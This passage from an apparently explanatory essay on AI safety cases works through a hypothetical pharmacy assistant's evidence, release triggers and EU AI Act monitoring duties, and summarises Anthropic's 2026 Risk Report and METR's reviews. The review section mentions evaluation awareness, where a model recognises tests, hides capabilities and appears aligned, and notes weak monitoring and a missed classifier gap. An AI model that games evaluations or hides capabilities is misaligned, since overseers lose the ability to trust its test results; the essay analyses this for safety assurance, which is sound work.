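0.95 × 0.999 ≈ 0.949

The true probability could be as high as 99.9%, because claim B might hold even if the tests were unrepresentative, but the safety case doesn't show that it would. Unlimited testing of the same kind would raise the guaranteed support only from 94.9% to 95%. A better realism check that raised confidence that the tests are representative from 95% to 99% would raise the guaranteed support to 98.9%.

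Other assumptions lower the regulator's confidence further. If the regulator also has a 2% doubt about the grader and a 1% doubt that the tested version is the one in use, the total doubt could reach 0.1 + 5 + 2 + 1 = 8.1%. This sum is an upper limit whether or not the doubts are related.

A small doubt can also account for most of the expected harm. Suppose the assumptions have a 5% chance of being false, and the failure rate is 1 in 100,000 if they are true and 1 in 1,000 if they are false. The average failure rate is then about 6 in 100,000, six times claim B's limit. More than four-fifths of that average comes from the unlikely case where the assumptions are false.

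### What a clean record is worth

The 99.9% needs its own justification. A 95% confidence bound is not the probability that claim B is true. To get that probability, the regulator has to start with beliefs about how likely each failure rate is and update them on the test result. Few people could defend such beliefs for every possible rate.

Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less from the regulator, who states one belief while the calculation uses worst-case assumptions for everything else. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) study this kind of reasoning in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. They start from the observation that people can rarely be certain of a safety claim, so expert judgment will continue to matter.

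Let θ be the regulator's probability, before the test, that the failure rate is at most y, a goal stricter than the claim's limit L. In the worst case, every good system fails at exactly y, which makes a clean test as unlikely as possible for it, and every bad system fails just above L, which gives it the best chance of passing. After n clean conversations:

probability that the claim is true ≥ θ(1 − y)^n / [θ(1 − y)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − L)^n]

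For claim B, L is 1 in 100,000. With y at 1 in a million, the results are:

| Belief before the test (θ) | Guaranteed belief after 300,000 clean conversations | Clean conversations needed for 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62% | 1,012,000 |
| 50% | 94% | 767,000 |
| 90% | 99.3% | 523,000 |

The same clean test leaves a sceptic at 62% and an optimist at 99.3%, so the regulator has to justify θ, for example with the record of earlier versions. The result also depends on the stricter goal. If the regulator gives claim B an even chance but will not commit to anything stronger, y equals L. The two likelihoods then cancel, and the guaranteed belief stays at 50% however long the test runs. The formula gives only the belief that the regulator can defend without further assumptions. The evidence is stronger than that, because nobody believes that all acceptable systems sit exactly at the limit.

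Failure-free use can count in the same way. Suppose the regulator is 90% sure that the proof and its assumptions make a violation of claim A impossible. The remaining 10% is the chance that violations happen at some unknown rate. A high rate would probably have caused a violation already, and a very low rate would be unlikely to cause one next month, so the risk is greatest at a rate in between. After one clean month, the chance of a violation in the following month is at most 2.6%. After twelve clean months, it is at most 0.3%.

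These figures hold only if the system doesn't change, use stays steady and somebody would notice a violation. Hostile users make steady use doubtful, because one who discovers a flaw in month 13 will exploit it repeatedly. Violations could also go unnoticed, since an order placed from a stolen phone looks valid in the log. For claim B, only conversations that a pharmacist or a calibrated grader has checked should count towards n.

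### Evidence that fails together

Suppose two lines of evidence each have a 10% chance of being misleading. If they are independent, both will mislead 1% of the time. But if one shared cause accounts for half of each 10%, both will mislead about 5.3% of the time.

The pharmacy's evidence shares causes in at least three places:

- **Grader:** the test, the replays and the monitoring may all use the same grading instructions. If those instructions ignore missing kidney warnings, all three look clean.
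- **Specification:** the pharmacy may derive both the formal rule for refills and the expected test results from one reading of its policy. If that reading lets a stranger order medicine for any child, the proof succeeds and the tests pass.
- **Population:** last winter's logs supply both the test questions and the replays. Neither includes the dialysis patients who arrive in June.

Littlewood and Wright examine such a combination mathematically in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (2007). The system is required to fail less than once in 1,000 demands. One leg of the argument is a test without failures, and the other is a successful proof that the system meets its specification. The test depends on an oracle, which decides whether each output is correct, and the proof depends on the specification. If either is wrong, they pessimistically assume that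 every system passes the corresponding check. In their model, an error in the specification can also make an error in the oracle more likely.

In one reasonably plausible example, adding the proof cut the doubt left by the test to a third. That gain is real, but much smaller than we would expect if the proof and the test were both strong and independent of each other. In other examples, a completely successful proof reduced confidence in the system.

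A simplified example shows how this can happen. Imagine 1,000 refill systems, each with a formal rule and a test grader based on the same reading of a policy:

- For 950 systems the reading is right. Of these, 855 are safe and pass the tests, and the tests catch all 95 unsafe ones.
- For 50 systems the reading is wrong. The grader shares the mistake, so all 50 pass the tests, although 15 are unsafe.

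The developers then attempt proofs. All 50 proofs that use a wrong rule succeed, because wrong rules are often lax. When the rule is right, harmless bugs block the proof for four-fifths of the safe systems.

| Systems that pass | Safe | Unsafe | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 890 | 15 | 1.7% |
| Tests and proof | 206 | 15 | 6.8% |

A successful proof makes it more likely that the rule was too easy to satisfy, which also casts doubt on the tests. If proofs succeeded for every safe system with the right rule, the share would stay at 1.7%. The pharmacy is close to this case because its ordering software is small.

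Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether the effect occurs when real experts judge real systems. They also assume that the test inputs match real use perfectly, which they call unrealistic, so their model leaves out doubt about whether the tests sample the right population.

The pharmacy can reduce the dependence by having a lawyer who has not seen the formal rule write the expected test results from the policy and the law. It can also have pharmacists label a random sample of conversations without seeing the grader's instructions. The money for these checks is better spent on them than on a larger test, because guaranteed support is already 94.9% and a larger test could not raise it above 95%.

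### A risk argument judged from outside

A section on misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is a recent public example, though its scope is much broader than dialogue. It covers catastrophic harm from models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, including models that the company uses internally.

The argument consists of eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone undetected. This claim rests on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the training these models received and an assessment of their alignment. A third is that the threat modelling is sufficient, which corresponds to the pharmacy's fifth sub-claim.

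Anthropic also lists limitations, including that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. This is the kind of shared weakness that Littlewood and Wright modelled, because a model that recognises tests could both hide a capability and appear well aligned.

In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on the success of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version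 led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

So the reviewers accepted the conclusion but rejected much of the support for it. The conclusion may not hold for later models, because safety that depends on limited capability shrinks with each stronger model, even if the company changes nothing else. Similarly, if a regulator approves the pharmacy's assistant mainly because it can only order refills, that approval should not carry over to a version that can change doses.

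Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted its text, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions while the company checked the text.

Reviewers with deeper access can reach a different kind of finding. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) had found that the February report did not adequately support its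 conclusion.

People also disagree about how far outsiders should trust the reviewer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says an evaluator needs, among other things, to be independent, which includes holding no equity in the company. It also announces employee-like access for a METR team. Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is too closely tied to the company, too thinly staffed and dependent on access that Anthropic can revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

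These objections do not identify an error in the reviews, and METR's willingness to criticise the evidence somewhat weakens the objections. But the point about authority is still valid, because a regulator should not let the pharmacy's vendor decide whether the public sees an unfavourable review.

### When evidence expires

Each change to the system, its users or the rules it follows removes some of the evidence in a safety case:

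| Change | Evidence that expires | Evidence that may survive |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Test results for claim B, the replay forecast and hostile tests of the model's replies | The proof for claim A, which assumes nothing about the model |
| New instructions or filter | Test results for claim B | The proof for claim A; the grader's calibration, if the style of replies is similar |
| New tool | The assumption that every order passes the check | Tests of conversations that cannot reach the tool |
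| New group of users | The claim that the test resembles real use | Results for the old groups, taken separately |
| New law or pharmacy policy | The formal rule and the expected test results | Tests of advice that the change does not affect |

Some of the evidence weakens with time alone, because customers' questions change and attackers publish new techniques. The pharmacy should therefore also give each piece of evidence an expiry date, perhaps three months for the realism check and a year for the proof's assumptions.

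Repeating the whole assessment after every small edit would be impractical. In 2025 Anthropic argued that its assessment of sabotage risk from two Claude models would also apply to future models within a specified scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The pharmacy could likewise list in advance the changes that leave its evidence valid, such as new opening hours in a separate database. The list should exclude any change to the text the model reads, unless a test has shown that changes of that kind do not matter.

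Expired results can still inform θ, the starting belief about a new version. If a good record with similar versions justifies raising θ from 50% to 90%, the number of clean conversations needed for 99.9% confidence falls by about a third, from 767,000 to 523,000. This reduction doesn't apply if the new model is too different for the old record to be relevant.

### Release stages and withdrawal triggers

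A staged release gives a new version to a growing share of customers. Before the release starts, the pharmacy should decide how long each stage lasts and which results would end the release, because by the time failures appear, managers will have money and reputation at stake.

Each stage of the plan below lasts a month. The plan assumes that the monitoring classifier catches 80% of dangerous conversations and that pharmacists read every flag. The last three columns give the chance that the pharmacy withdraws the new version, depending on that version's true failure rate.

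| Share of customers | Conversations | Confirmed failures that trigger withdrawal | Rate 1 in 100,000 | Rate 1 in 10,000 | Rate 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 2 | 0.3% | 19% | 99.7% |
| 5% | 50,000 | 3 | 0.8% | 76% | Over 99.9% |
| 25% | 250,000 | 6 | 1.7% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The small stage catches gross faults while few customers are exposed. It will probably miss a failure rate ten times claim B's limit, so the larger stages need their own triggers. Passing all three stages is still weak evidence that the failure rate is below the limit, because a version that failed at twice the limit would average four confirmed failures in the last stage and usually pass it.

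Claim A needs a stricter trigger. A single order that lacks a verified identity or a valid prescription should shut off the ordering tool immediately, while the assistant continues to answer questions. Dangerous advice should trigger a switch to the previous version or a human pharmacist, because patients left without advice can also be harmed.

The pharmacy also needs triggers for failures in its monitoring, because a broken classifier can produce as few confirmed failures as a safe assistant. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the company's report, describes an eleven-month gap, which Anthropic had not noticed earlier, in a classifier against chemical and biological misuse. The pharmacy could feed 50 known dangerous conversations into its monitoring each week, of which a working classifier would flag about 40. The release should stop if the classifier flagged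 fewer than 30 or if unread flags were more than a week old.

Each trigger should be a count or a date that two people would read the same way. METR could find it plausible that Anthropic had crossed an early warning threshold that the company did not report crossing, partly because accelerated research is harder to count than unauthorised refills. The plan should also name the person who can withdraw the release without further approval, and the pharmacy should practise restoring the old version before it has to.

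### Monitoring duties in the EU

The European Union's AI Act makes monitoring a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 72 requires the provider to have a documented plan and to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime. The data must let the provider evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements.

Under Article 73, the provider must report a serious incident once it establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so. The deadline is generally 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, or 10 days if somebody has died. A business that uses the system, as the pharmacy would if it bought the assistant from a vendor, must monitor it, inform the provider of risks and keep any logs it controls for at least six months.

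An amendment called the Digital Omnibus has delayed these duties. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the rules for high-risk systems now start on December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. An assistant that calculates doses for individual patients could count as a medical device. If so, it would probably fall in the later group, and injuries would be reported through the medical-device system instead.

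The Act does not set a tolerated failure rate or a sample size. A provider could therefore document its plan, keep complete logs and report incidents on time, yet read too few conversations to notice that claim B was false.
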